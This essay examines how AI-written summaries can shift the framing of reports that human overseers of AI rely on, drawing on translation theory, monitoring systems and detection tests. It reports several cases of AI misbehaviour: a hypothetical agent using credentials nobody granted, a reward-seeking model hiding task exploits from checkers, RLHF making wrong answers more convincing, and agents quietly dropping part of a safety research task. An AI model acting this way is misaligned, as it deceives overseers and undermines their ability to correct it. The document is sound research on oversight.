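Mona Baker studies translation in political conflicts, and selection is central to her work. *Reframing Conflict in Translation* examines how translators accentuate, undermine or modify the contested parts of a text. Her book *Translation and Conflict* (2006) groups the methods under four headings: temporal and spatial framing, selective appropriation, labelling and the repositioning of participants.

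All four have counterparts in the database summary. "Up from 95%" places the result in time, as the latest step in a story of progress. The summariser used selective appropriation when it kept the predecessor and dropped the limit. It used labelling when it called twelve uses of other people's credentials "some cases". Baker's own example of labelling is the events of 1997 in Hong Kong, which the standard English term describes as a transfer of sovereignty and the standard Chinese term as a return to the motherland. Finally, the summariser repositioned the reviewer, who had withheld consent, as someone who seems to be offering advice.

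Hijjo, Kaur and Kadhim (2019), in *Reframing the Arabic Narratives on Daesh in the English Media*, applied Baker's scheme to texts that resemble summaries. They compared 46 Arabic editorials with the 25 English articles that the Middle East Media Research Institute, a Washington organisation, made from them, often by publishing excerpts from several editorials under one title. One Arabic headline called, roughly, for "another address" and "security" for people willing to fight in Syria. In the English headline, a Saudi journalist declared that al-Qaeda had twisted the notion of jihad there. Hijjo and colleagues attribute such changes to the organisation's political agenda, but comparing the texts can't establish why they differ, and the researchers did not test the effect on readers.

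Linguists have a more exact vocabulary for stance. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026), a study of reframed news, draws on *appraisal theory*, which treats evaluative wording as a system that analysts can describe. James Martin and Peter White, the theory's main developers, divide that system into three parts: *attitude*, the feeling or judgement expressed; *engagement*, how much room the writer leaves for other views; and *graduation*, how much the writer strengthens or softens the wording. Munday has applied the theory to translation.

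Coded this way, the reviewer's note is unfavourable to immediate access (attitude), treats waiting as required (engagement) and covers all 12 cases (graduation). The summary weakens all three. Two coders will not always agree on these labels, but they can identify where they disagree.

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* also gives a reason to preserve stance from the start. Its benchmark pairs news texts with versions that state the same facts in a different frame, and records every change. Language models from three families tried to identify the reframing and undo it. They preserved the facts much more easily than they restored the original presentation, and they could not always reverse a reframing they had recognised. An overseer who suspects a summary is slanted should therefore go back to the source rather than ask another model to neutralise the text.

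### When the source is slanted

In oversight, the source often doesn't deserve the faithful treatment assumed so far. Agents write many of the reports that a summariser condenses, and Yang and colleagues found that agents often claim more in such reports than the records support. A summariser that preserves the tone of such a report passes the exaggeration on to the overseer.

Removing all evaluation from a summary may not make it neutral. Baker argues that translators have no privileged position of neutrality, because they are always inside some account of events themselves. The database agent example shows the difficulty even if one doesn't fully accept that argument. If the summariser gives the 3% without a comparison, overseers will supply their own. Removing evaluation would also remove the reviewer's condition, which may be the most useful sentence in the source.

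A better approach is for the summariser to answer the overseer's question and attribute any slant in the source to its author. If the overseer is asking about write access and the agent's report is all about how much it has improved, the summariser should look for whatever bears on write access, however the report is organised. It should also tell the overseer that the agent emphasised its improvement, without adopting that emphasis.

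Suppose the database agent had written its own account of the tests and called the 12 breaches "minor deviations". A summariser that adopts this slant reports minor deviations in 12 tests. One that erases it reports that in 12 tests the agent used credentials nobody had given it, which is accurate and much better. One that attributes the slant reports the same and adds that the agent described these breaches as minor. The addition is useful because an agent that takes other people's credentials and considers it minor is more worrying than one that reports the same act as a serious fault.

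Attribution fits Jakobson's description of translation as reported speech, in which a translator passes on someone else's message. But it takes up space, and the reporting verb can add a slant. In appraisal theory, "the agent claims" distances the writer from the statement, "the agent shows" endorses it, and "the agent writes" does neither. Using "writes" for both reviewers and agents is safer, because a summariser that says reviewers "show" and agents "claim" has judged between them before the overseer can.

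None of this helps much when the agent under review is also the summariser. It can carefully attribute every opinion and still choose which facts and opinions appear. Somebody else should then set the question and the standard, and the figures should come from the logs.

### The frame specification

These decisions can go into a *frame specification*, a written list of what a summary must keep for a given oversight question. The list should be made before summarising. Schäffner's account of skopos theory supports this order, since on that theory nobody can translate properly until somebody has specified the translation's purpose.

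Jakobson's work suggests why the list should have fixed fields. He argued that languages differ in what they must convey, not in what they may convey. In English one can write "I hired a worker" without saying whether the worker was a man or a woman, but a Russian writer has to specify. Similarly, ordinary English prose lets a summary report a breach rate without stating the limit, and a required field for the limit would prevent this.

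Someone translating "I hired a worker" into Russian without knowing the worker's sex has to ask or guess. A language model that has to fill in a field may well guess when the source doesn't give the answer, so every field needs to allow "not stated in the source".

The specification has seven fields. The first is the question, which determines what belongs in the others. The second is the *decision threshold*, the result at which the verdict would change. The reference point, which is the standard a result is compared against, is often the same figure, but it needs its own field because some decisions have no threshold. In a choice between two agents, for example, each agent is compared against the other.

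The *denominator* is the number and kind of cases behind a figure. A reader who sees only "97% of tests" can't tell whether there were 400 tests or 40. This information is easily lost in a summary. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* cites Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who found that AI summaries of scientific studies often omit the details that limit a finding's scope, and so overgeneralise it.

A summary needs a field for the actor because grammar can shift responsibility, as *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* notes from earlier research on news. "Unauthorised credentials were used in 12 tests" leaves out the culprit, and "Weak access controls exposed credentials in 12 tests" has a different culprit from the one in the source. The field should also record what the actor did, so that the summary keeps the type of breach.

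Stance and certainty share a field because a writer who weakens one usually weakens the other. This field should also name the person who made the judgement. The last field is for dissent, which is any view or evidence against the main judgement. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which studies what survives when AI models pass texts to one another, uses measures that would suit the dissent field. It counts phrases that attribute a view to someone, such as "some argue", and records whether a text mentions that every option has drawbacks.

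| Field | What to write down | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The verdict the overseer must reach | Whether to give the agent write access to the production database |
| Decision threshold | The result that would change the verdict | A breach rate above 1% |
| Reference point | The standard to put next to the main figure | The 1% limit; the predecessor's 5% may follow it but not replace it |
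| Denominator | How many cases the figure covers, and of what kind | 400 tests: 12 with a breach, 388 without |
| Actor | Who did what | The agent used credentials that nobody had given it |
| Stance and certainty | Who judged the result, how, and how firmly | The reviewer wants access to wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases; the cause is unknown |
| Dissent | Views or evidence against the main judgement | None in the source, which has only one reviewer |

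The overseer can fill in the right-hand column without reading the whole source. The question, the threshold and the reference point come from the company's own policy, so the overseer can write them down before any test has run. For the other four fields, the overseer only needs to instruct the summariser to carry over whatever the source contains. It is still worth having a person complete all seven fields from the full source in a few cases, because this produces an answer key for checking the summariser.

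A summary that meets the specification could read:

> In 12 of 400 tests, the agent used credentials that nobody had given it, and it stayed within its permissions in the other 388. That is a breach rate of 3%, above the company's limit of 1%. The reviewer wrote that access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases.

This version is 50 words long, more than twice the original 19. The extra length hardly matters for one decision about a production database, but an overseer with 200 such summaries to read in a morning would notice it. The specification should therefore be stricter for decisions that are hard to reverse, while for routine ones the overseer might require only the question, the threshold and the reviewer's stance.

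Fixed fields can also miss anything nobody expected. If the agent had switched off its own logging during one test, a summariser asked to report credentials might leave that out. An instruction to add anything else that could change the answer to the question would help, but it relies on the summariser's judgement, and the specification was meant to reduce that reliance.

The overseer can also set a bad question. A manager keen to launch might ask how much safer the new agent is than the old one, and a summariser that followed the specification perfectly would lead with that comparison. Writing the question down doesn't prevent this, but it lets colleagues see the question and object to it.

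Sometimes the old agent's result would be the right reference point. If the old agent already had write access and the company had to keep one of the two in service, the summary should open with the comparison and add that a gap of this size could easily be chance. It should still include the limit, since both agents exceed it.

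## How a summarising system comes to change the frame

A frame specification lists what a summary must keep, but many summaries are produced in several steps, and the frame can change at any of them. Anthropic's monitoring system is a useful example because its designers published how it works, how they checked it and what reviewers did with the results.

### From single interactions to a report on a user

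Anthropic built the system for the October 2024 launch of computer use, a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Sumers and colleagues, who described the system in February 2025, were worried about actions that look innocent one at a time. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately will have difficulty distinguishing the two.

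The system works in two layers. In the first, a language model reads one interaction, including everything the user sent and Claude produced, and writes a structured summary of the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. In the second, a model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report that breaks down the kinds of use and analyses potential harms. The summariser's instructions also define harm tiers, which are levels of seriousness with examples, and the model assigns a tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to choose what people review.

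A reviewer first reads the report on the user. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer also reads the interactions it cites and a random sample of others.

This is a sensible way to find abuse among a huge number of users, but it is better at catching reports that make harmless users look dangerous than reports that make dangerous users look harmless. Reviewers check the source when a user looks dangerous, so they should find the mistake, but they have no reason to check when the user looks harmless.

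### What Anthropic asked its raters

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked the first layer by comparing summaries with the original interactions, some from real use and others from staff deliberately testing the system's defences. They rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". For accuracy, 96% of summaries got "Mostly" or better, and for completeness 98% did. "Mostly" allowed for minor deficiencies, so these figures count the summaries that were good enough for judging harm, and the share of flawless ones may be lower.

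Neither question was about the frame. A rater could have given a badly slanted summary the lowest grade, which covered misleading information, but nothing prompted raters to look for slant. The database summary would have done well on this test. All its statements are true, so it would have earned a "Yes" for accuracy. Its completeness grade would depend on whether the rater considered the 1% limit important, and a rater without a frame specification would have to guess.

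Sumers and colleagues found the second layer harder to check because its reports contain more abstract inferences. They compared the harm tiers with reviewers' judgements, using precision (the share of flagged cases that were real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the system flagged). They then adjusted the summariser's instructions to improve the match.

However, the reviewers had formed those judgements after reading the same reports. If a report's framing had swayed a reviewer, their agreement would have counted as a success, and the adjustments would have made such framing more likely. Reading the original interactions reduces this problem but does not remove it. A better check would have some reviewers judge the interactions before seeing any report.

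### Selection under a length limit

If the first layer reduces 200,000 tokens to 400, it writes one token for every 500 it reads, so the summary's content depends almost entirely on what the summariser selects as important.

A useful summary gives some parts of its source more than a proportional share of space, so the summariser needs a basis for choosing which parts. The database agent breached its permissions in 3% of its tests, and a 50-word summary that gave every test equal space would have only 1.5 words for the breaches.

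Models still have trouble with this kind of judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and on research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model may not reliably check its own selection.

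These were research tasks, so the result applies only loosely to summaries for overseers. It may also soon be out of date. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%.

A tight length limit also favours points that can be stated briefly. "Up from 95%" takes three words. The reviewer's condition, that access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases, takes ten, and it makes little sense unless the summary has already mentioned the cases.

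Selection happens on a larger scale when a system chooses which records people see at all. Anthropic now also uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor its own staff's use of Claude. According to the company's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the tool flags the most concerning actions for researchers, who read about 50 records of agents' work a week by hand.

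The tool belongs to a second stage of monitoring that also filters out false alarms. That stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it lost most of the genuine problems the first stage had caught. The figures don't separate the problems the tool lost from those the filter lost.

As thezvi points out, random losses would matter less than patterned ones, because enough problems would still get through for somebody to notice. The same is true of reframing, since if a summariser consistently treats one kind of conduct as unremarkable, researchers may never see the examples that would reveal the mistake.

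### Templates that impose a question

A template makes summaries easier to compare, but it also fixes what each one is about before the summariser has read anything. Anthropic's first layer records the user's intent, which the summariser usually has to infer because a log of clicks rarely shows it. If the summariser writes "testing a website", the second layer is told that the user was testing a website, even if the clicks fitted a click farm just as well. After a few hundred such summaries, the evidence for testing looks overwhelming, even though they all repeat the same assumption.

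The second layer can also correct the first. A model that reads the summaries together may easily detect a pattern that no single interaction reveals, such as the same click repeated thousands of times across different advertisements. This is the main reason Anthropic added the second layer. But the correction works only if the first layer has recorded what the user did as well as the inferred reason.

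The harm tiers also require the summariser to judge how serious the user's conduct was. That suits the Safeguards team but causes problems when somebody reuses the summaries for another purpose. A product manager who wants to know how well Claude completes its tasks would mostly learn that few users are dangerous. Similarly, a template for the database agent with a field for "change since the previous version" would produce "up from 95%" every time. If the template had no field for the safety limit, the summariser could follow it perfectly and still leave out the most important figure.

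An open instruction can let a summariser report harms that its template does not list. Anthropic told its summariser to flag clearly harmful behaviour even if it was not on the written list of harms, and the summariser flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. It is less clear whether such an instruction can get a summariser to report a different kind of problem. Anthropic's summariser was still looking for harm by users, and it might not have flagged a serious mistake by Claude with an innocent user.

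### How hedges and dissent drop out

Hedges are easy to lose because a sentence usually still makes sense without them. "The agent probably misread its instructions" becomes "the agent misread its instructions", which is shorter and reads better. Dissent is usually a minority view, so a summariser that reports what most of the record shows will leave it out.

Harm tiers can also hide which cases are borderline. A case that falls between two tiers has to go into one of them, and someone who sees only the tier can't tell it from a clear case. Sumers and colleagues criticise classifiers for reducing an interaction to a single value, and a tier has the same weakness. The accompanying text can express doubt, but only if the summariser mentions it.

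Several small losses can add up to a reversal. Suppose the reviewer of the database agent had written:

> Access should wait until somebody has explained the 12 cases. A fault in the test set-up is possible, but I doubt it.

Three layers of summary might then read:

> 1. The reviewer wants the 12 cases explained before access. A test fault is possible.
>
> 2. The reviewer asked for an explanation of 12 cases, which may be due to a test fault.
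>
> 3. The review suggested follow-up on possible test faults.

The first layer drops the reviewer's doubt about the test fault, the second drops the link to access, and the third drops the cases themselves. The overseer sees only the explanation that the reviewer thought unlikely, with no hint that access was in question.

A checker who compared each line only with the one above it would find little to object to. Wu and colleagues' labellers checked the higher-level book summaries this way. It becomes obvious that the condition is missing only when someone compares the last line with the reviewer's own words.

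### How changes build up over layers

Small risks of changing the frame can accumulate quickly across layers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer has a 5% chance of changing the frame, the layers are independent, and no later layer undoes a change. The chance that three layers all preserve the frame is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance of a changed frame at the end. Three layers is realistic, since an agent may write a report on its own work before a system like Anthropic's summarises it twice.

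The layers are unlikely to be independent. The same model often writes all of them from similar instructions, so a record that causes a failure in one layer may well cause one in another. With a fixed 5% failure rate per layer, the total would range from 5% if all the failures fell on the same records to 15% if they never overlapped, so 14.3% is already close to the worst case.

But the same dependence can make the changes that do occur more harmful. Random changes partly cancel out for an overseer who reads many reports, whereas a habit of softening reviewers' conditions always favours approval.

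The risk also probably doesn't stay at 5%, because higher layers draw broader conclusions from text that has already lost much of its detail. If the chance of a change rose from 5% in the first layer to 10% in the second and 15% in the third, the total would be 27.3%, nearly double the original estimate.

The assumption that changes never reverse is too pessimistic for some changes and about right for others. If each later layer had a 20% chance of restoring a changed frame, the share of summaries with a changed frame after three layers would fall from 14.3% to 11.6%. A later layer can turn a success rate back into a failure rate, but it can't recover a missing safety limit unless it has the source or the specification. Even when given the facts, the models in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* often failed to restore the original presentation.

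The calculation follows a single point up through the layers, but a report on a user draws on hundreds of summaries. In Anthropic's check, 4% of summaries fell below "Mostly" for accuracy. At that rate, a report based on 200 summaries would include about eight with major faults. Those eight might make no difference among so many, but they might also be the most striking, and so the ones the summariser features.

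### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. This training rewards whatever raises approval, whether or not it makes the output better.

A summary can easily win a rater's approval without being good. A rater with only two minutes has no time to open the source, and will tend to like a summary that is clear, confident and easy to act on, as the database summary is.

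Having raters check facts helps less than one might expect, because if they catch false statements but miss slant, training may teach the summariser to get higher ratings through emphasis instead.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval, can make wrong work more convincing. They trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the results. The training raised approval without making the models better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

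On the reading questions, the trained model sometimes defended a wrong answer with selected evidence, which comes close to emphasis framing, and sometimes with invented evidence, which is an error. The models studied are now old, and the study counted wrong answers rather than true but slanted ones. But the pressure it identified does not depend on the age of the model, because overseers are still short of time.

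More recent evidence concerns another text that overseers read, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning stops being a reliable guide to those intentions. Anthropic found that it had repeatedly exposed this reasoning to the reward calculation by accident. The affected share of training episodes ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

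According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that the exposure substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. This is suggestive at best, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than the model before it, and greater capability alone could make a model better at concealment.

In a more direct test, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward for its own sake. When researchers told the model they would check whether it was exploiting flaws in its tasks, it often tried to hide the exploits. When nothing suggested a reward or a grader, it still behaved much as intended. The experiment shows that a model trained to seek reward can learn to manage what its checkers see. However, Anthropic produced this behaviour on purpose, and the experiment did not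 involve writing summaries for overseers.

### Accidental and strategic reframing

Reframing is *accidental* when it results from a length limit, a template or a habit of wording, even if it favours one verdict. It is *strategic* when the summariser chooses a frame because of the verdict it expects the overseer to reach. A persuasive style learnt from raters can be accidental. For example, a model may describe every agent by its successes because raters liked cheerful summaries, without aiming to influence the overseer's verdict.

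A single summary rarely shows whether the system changed the frame by accident or on purpose. It could write "The agent stayed within its permissions in 97% of tests" in either case. Patterns across many summaries are more informative. A length limit should affect reports on all agents in much the same way. If a summariser softened only its own failures, or softened failures only when they could affect a release, the pattern would be harder to dismiss as an accident. Even then, the summariser might have learned it from human writing, where people are often gentle about their own mistakes.

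Whether the change was accidental or strategic matters most to whoever has to repair the system. A better template can fix an accidental change, but a strategic summariser could fill it in to suit its own ends. The overseer deciding on write access needs to know the motive less, because the missing 1% limit does the same damage in both cases.

### Three days of normal scores

Section 5.2.2 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a case in which AI agents dropped part of an assignment and staff did not notice at first. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* retells it in detail. Several Claude agents working on a safety research project shared a notebook and submitted their results to an automated scoring system. Researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work mainly through scores, results and summaries.

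One agent recorded a concern about the assignment. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve existing ones. It wrote this decision in the shared notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the reason in the notebook.

The agents had replaced the task. The researchers wanted new techniques, but the scores measured the quality of whatever the agents submitted. As long as the agents did the whole job, the scores were a fair guide to both. Once the agents dropped the search for new techniques, a good score meant only that the remaining work was going well, even if every score was accurate. The agents made this substitution in the work itself, whereas in the database summary the summariser made it, by giving a true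 figure about improvement in place of an answer about safety.

We can learn much less from the incident about how the summaries were worded, because neither commentary quotes the ones that staff read. Those summaries may have left the decision out or mentioned it too vaguely for anyone to notice. Or they may have stated it plainly to staff who were paying more attention to the scores, in which case better wording would not have helped. The case therefore does not prove that a summariser reframed the agents' work.

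It is also weak evidence of strategic concealment, because an agent trying to hide its decision would be unlikely to write it in a notebook that staff could open. Still, the agent held back effort without telling the researchers directly. thezvi considers this a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, and argues that Claude should be free to refuse such work openly. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company was troubled that the behaviour had spread from agent to agent through the notebook. In future, agents might do the same without writing down their reasons.

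The case also bears on one of the Risk Report's main safety arguments. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly holds back effort across much of its safety work, is likely to be mitigated, partly because researchers remain sceptical and would notice a severe delay. The incident supports this up to a point, since slow progress led somebody to the notebook within three days. But *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* objects that sceptical people still need something odd to make them look. If the agents had improved the existing techniques a little faster, the project might have seemed on schedule, and the notebook could have gone unread for much longer.

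## Testing the text for a changed frame

In the notebook case, somebody found the dropped work because progress was slow. Testing the summaries themselves doesn't require waiting for such a symptom. At least five tests can detect a changed frame from the text, and they take very different amounts of work. A program can run the least laborious on thousands of summaries overnight, while the most laborious takes two or three people per summary. Researchers have used some of these tests on summaries of news, product reviews, science and care records, but apparently never on summaries written for overseers of AI.

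### Counting changed labels

The cheapest test labels the tone of the source, labels the tone of the summary, and counts how often the two differ. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used three labels: positive, neutral and negative. Their label-change rate is

φ = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[label of source *i* ≠ label of summary *i*]

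where *n* is the number of source-summary pairs and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. If 30 of 200 summaries have a different label from their source, the rate is 15%.

An earlier version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* tested GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3-mini on 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. Rates of changed framing ran from 21.9% to 26.2% for interviews and from 14.5% to 34.5% for reviews, averaging 21.86% overall. The published version (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), which also tests how summaries affect shoppers' choices, puts the average at 26.42%. Its six models included a Qwen model and a larger Gemma model, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

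Few of these changes were reversals between positive and negative. In the first version, reversals occurred in 0.1% to 0.8% of the interviews and 1.6% to 4.0% of the reviews. The other changes were into or out of neutral, where the right label is hardest to determine. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps and wallpapers, complains about its storage, and is returning it. The labeller called the review neutral and the summary, which is mostly complaints, negative. That counts as a changed frame, although a shopper might think the summary conveyed the customer's verdict well.

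Mistakes by the labeller also inflate the rate. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and each text has a 10% chance of being mislabelled, independently of the others. A pair whose tone hasn't changed will look changed whenever exactly one of its labels is wrong, so a summariser that never changed the tone would still score 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against the star ratings of 500 reviews and found it 92% accurate. Independent errors at that rate would produce a false change about 14.7% of the time. Three of their four models had measured change rates between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews, so labelling errors alone could account for nearly all of those changes. If the same error rate applied throughout, and there were only two labels, an observed rate of 21.86% would correspond to a true rate of about 10%.

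That correction is probably too harsh. If the labeller gets a review wrong, it will probably get the summary wrong in the same way, and two matching errors don't register as a change. Some of the 8% may also be reviews whose star ratings don't match their text. Labelling error also can't explain Phi-3-mini's 34.5%. But sampling error on 1,000 pairs is under three percentage points, so anyone repeating the test should improve the labels before collecting more pairs. One way to check the labels is to include control pairs, in which people have reworded a source and agreed that the tone is the same. The label-change rate on those pairs shows how much of the headline figure is noise.

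Even perfect tone labels would be only a proxy for the frame. The database summary would probably fail the test, because the reviewer's note is unfavourable and the summary sounds favourable. But a summary that read "Twelve breaches in 400 tests are too many to prove any improvement on the predecessor" would pass, because it is as unfavourable as the source, even though it omits the safety limit and the reviewer's condition. The test can also fail a good summary, since a plain statement of the breach count, the limit and the reviewer's condition might well be labelled neutral rather than unfavourable.

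The rate also doesn't measure the direction of changes, although changes that all lean one way do more harm than changes that cancel out. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025) found that several well-known models leaned consistently towards the Democrats when summarising 20,344 news articles on five disputed issues in US politics. The largest differences on their polarisation measure were 9.49% for gun control and 6.14% for healthcare. A lean of that size would be nearly impossible to see in a single summary.

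A program can also check for lopsided emphasis with little computation. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and measured how similar in meaning the summary was to each. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin; the figure in the published version was 10.12%. This would be a useful warning sign for a test report that ends with the reviewer's conclusions, though some documents deserve a summary that emphasizes their opening.

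Quick tests like these are best for choosing which summaries people should check by hand. The sample should include some summaries that passed, so that people can find out what the tests miss.

### Labelling the summary alone

Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark labels whether a summary presents its article through an interpretive lens, which is much closer to framing than tone is. It covers 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. A jury of three OpenAI models voted on each summary's label, and an expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. The jury and the experts agreed with a kappa of about 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

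Pastorino and Moosavi used the 320 expert labels to correct the jury's results. The experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries the jury had flagged and in 16.3% of those it had not. The corrected estimate therefore weights each flagged summary by 0.778 and each unflagged one by 0.163. If the jury flags 10 summaries in 100, the estimated framing rate is (10 × 0.778 + 90 × 0.163) / 100, or about 22.5%. If it flags none, the estimate is still 16.3%.

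Applying the published weights is reasonable for BBC summaries like the ones the experts read. Elsewhere it could give badly wrong estimates, because the weights depend on how common framing is in the material as well as on how good the jury is. For example, suppose a hypothetical jury catches 83% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 21% of the others. Where 47% of summaries are framed, its weights would be close to the published ones. Where only 5% are framed, just 17% of its flags would be correct, and about 1% of the summaries it passes would be framed. Applying the published weights there would give an estimate of 31%, about six times the true rate. A company that wants to use this method on incident reports first needs experts to label a sample of them.

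The benchmark also compares AI summaries with human-written ones. By its estimate, the human writers framed 31% of the summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Many of the larger models exceeded both figures. These figures show only whether a summary uses framing. To measure whether it preserves the article's framing, the jury would also have to label the articles, and errors in both sets of labels would then add up, as they do for tone.

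### Lost qualifiers

A label can also target one specific kind of loss. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three ways of making a result broader than the original:

- A statement about a counted or specified group becomes a *generic*, a claim about the whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
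- The past tense, which describes one study, becomes the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

For example, in one trial, a weekly injection of dulaglutide at two specified doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety. A summary of the database agent's results would change the frame in the same way if it turned "stayed within its permissions in 388 of 400 tests" into "stays within its permissions", and then into "is suitable for write access".

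The results varied widely between models. Broad conclusions were 56 to 73 percentage points more common in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries than in the abstracts, depending on the prompt. For the Claude models, the gap was at most 20 points. On 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries experts wrote for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*.

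Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90% overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as people told not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this explanation. A company can't assume a summary is accurate just because the prompt asked for accuracy.

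Their data also show why a tester should compare each summary with its own source, not just the totals. Of 200 abstracts, 108 had a broad conclusion, as did 105 of Claude 2's summaries of them. Ten summaries had gained a broad conclusion and 13 had lost one, so 23 had changed even though the totals differed by only three.

### Raters with a frame specification

Labels are cheap because they ignore most of what an overseer needs. A rater with the source, the summary and a completed frame specification can check each field separately and mark it as kept, weakened, replaced or missing. The database summary does very badly:

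| Field | What the summary gives | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the agent has improved | Replaced |
| Decision threshold | Nothing about the 1% limit | Missing |
| Reference point | The predecessor's 95% | Replaced |
| Denominator | "Tests", but not how many | Weakened |
| Actor | The agent, but not what it did | Weakened |
| Stance and certainty | "Suggested follow-up" | Weakened |
| Dissent | None in the source | Not applicable |

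The summary changes or omits all six applicable fields. The marks should stay separate, because an average doesn't show which fields were lost. A summary that keeps five of six fields scores 83%, but if the sixth is the safety limit, the overseer may approve an agent that exceeds it.

When this test fails, it is usually because the raters know too much. A rater who has just read that access should wait may see that condition in the word "follow-up", but an overseer who reads only the summary could not. It helps to ask raters to copy out the words that express each field, since they can't copy a condition that the summary doesn't state.

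Raters also disagree. In a validation study in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), two people scored 73 claims from 1 to 5 for how far each went beyond its evidence. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. Raters should find it easier to agree on marks tied to a named field and a quotation than on a general score, though nobody has compared the two.

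AI raters are much cheaper but have biases of their own. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that models judging summaries can favour a text because of where it appears in the comparison, or because they wrote it. They may also be especially likely to miss lost qualifiers. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models gave scientific conclusions and generics higher ratings than either laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. A model with that preference may not flag "stays within its permissions".

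### Searching for what the summary left out

Singha Roy and colleagues also offer the best recent evidence on how current models handle mixed sources. Most of the studies described so far tested models from 2024 or earlier, and even the newest models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study date from early 2025. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT Sol 5.6, on research reports that draw on many documents. They use the term *smoothing* for drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

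Their procedure extracts the main conclusions from a report. One AI agent then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the evidence by topic to keep comparisons within the same topic, and an AI judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

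A score of 3 or more means material smoothing. Depending on the question set, 25% to 27% of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored that high, as did 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates are probably too high, since one of the human raters confirmed only 62% of the judge's flags, but newer models clearly still have the problem.

The system was especially prone to smoothing when asked which of two approaches was more promising, because it dropped qualifications to justify its choice. An overseer who asks "Which agent is safer?" may therefore get a more decisive answer than the tests support.

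The sceptical search is the part most worth borrowing. Given "97% of tests, up from 95%", it would quickly find the 1% limit and the reviewer's condition. But the full procedure starts from stated conclusions, so it might miss the database summary, which gives two percentages and leaves the overseer to draw the conclusion.

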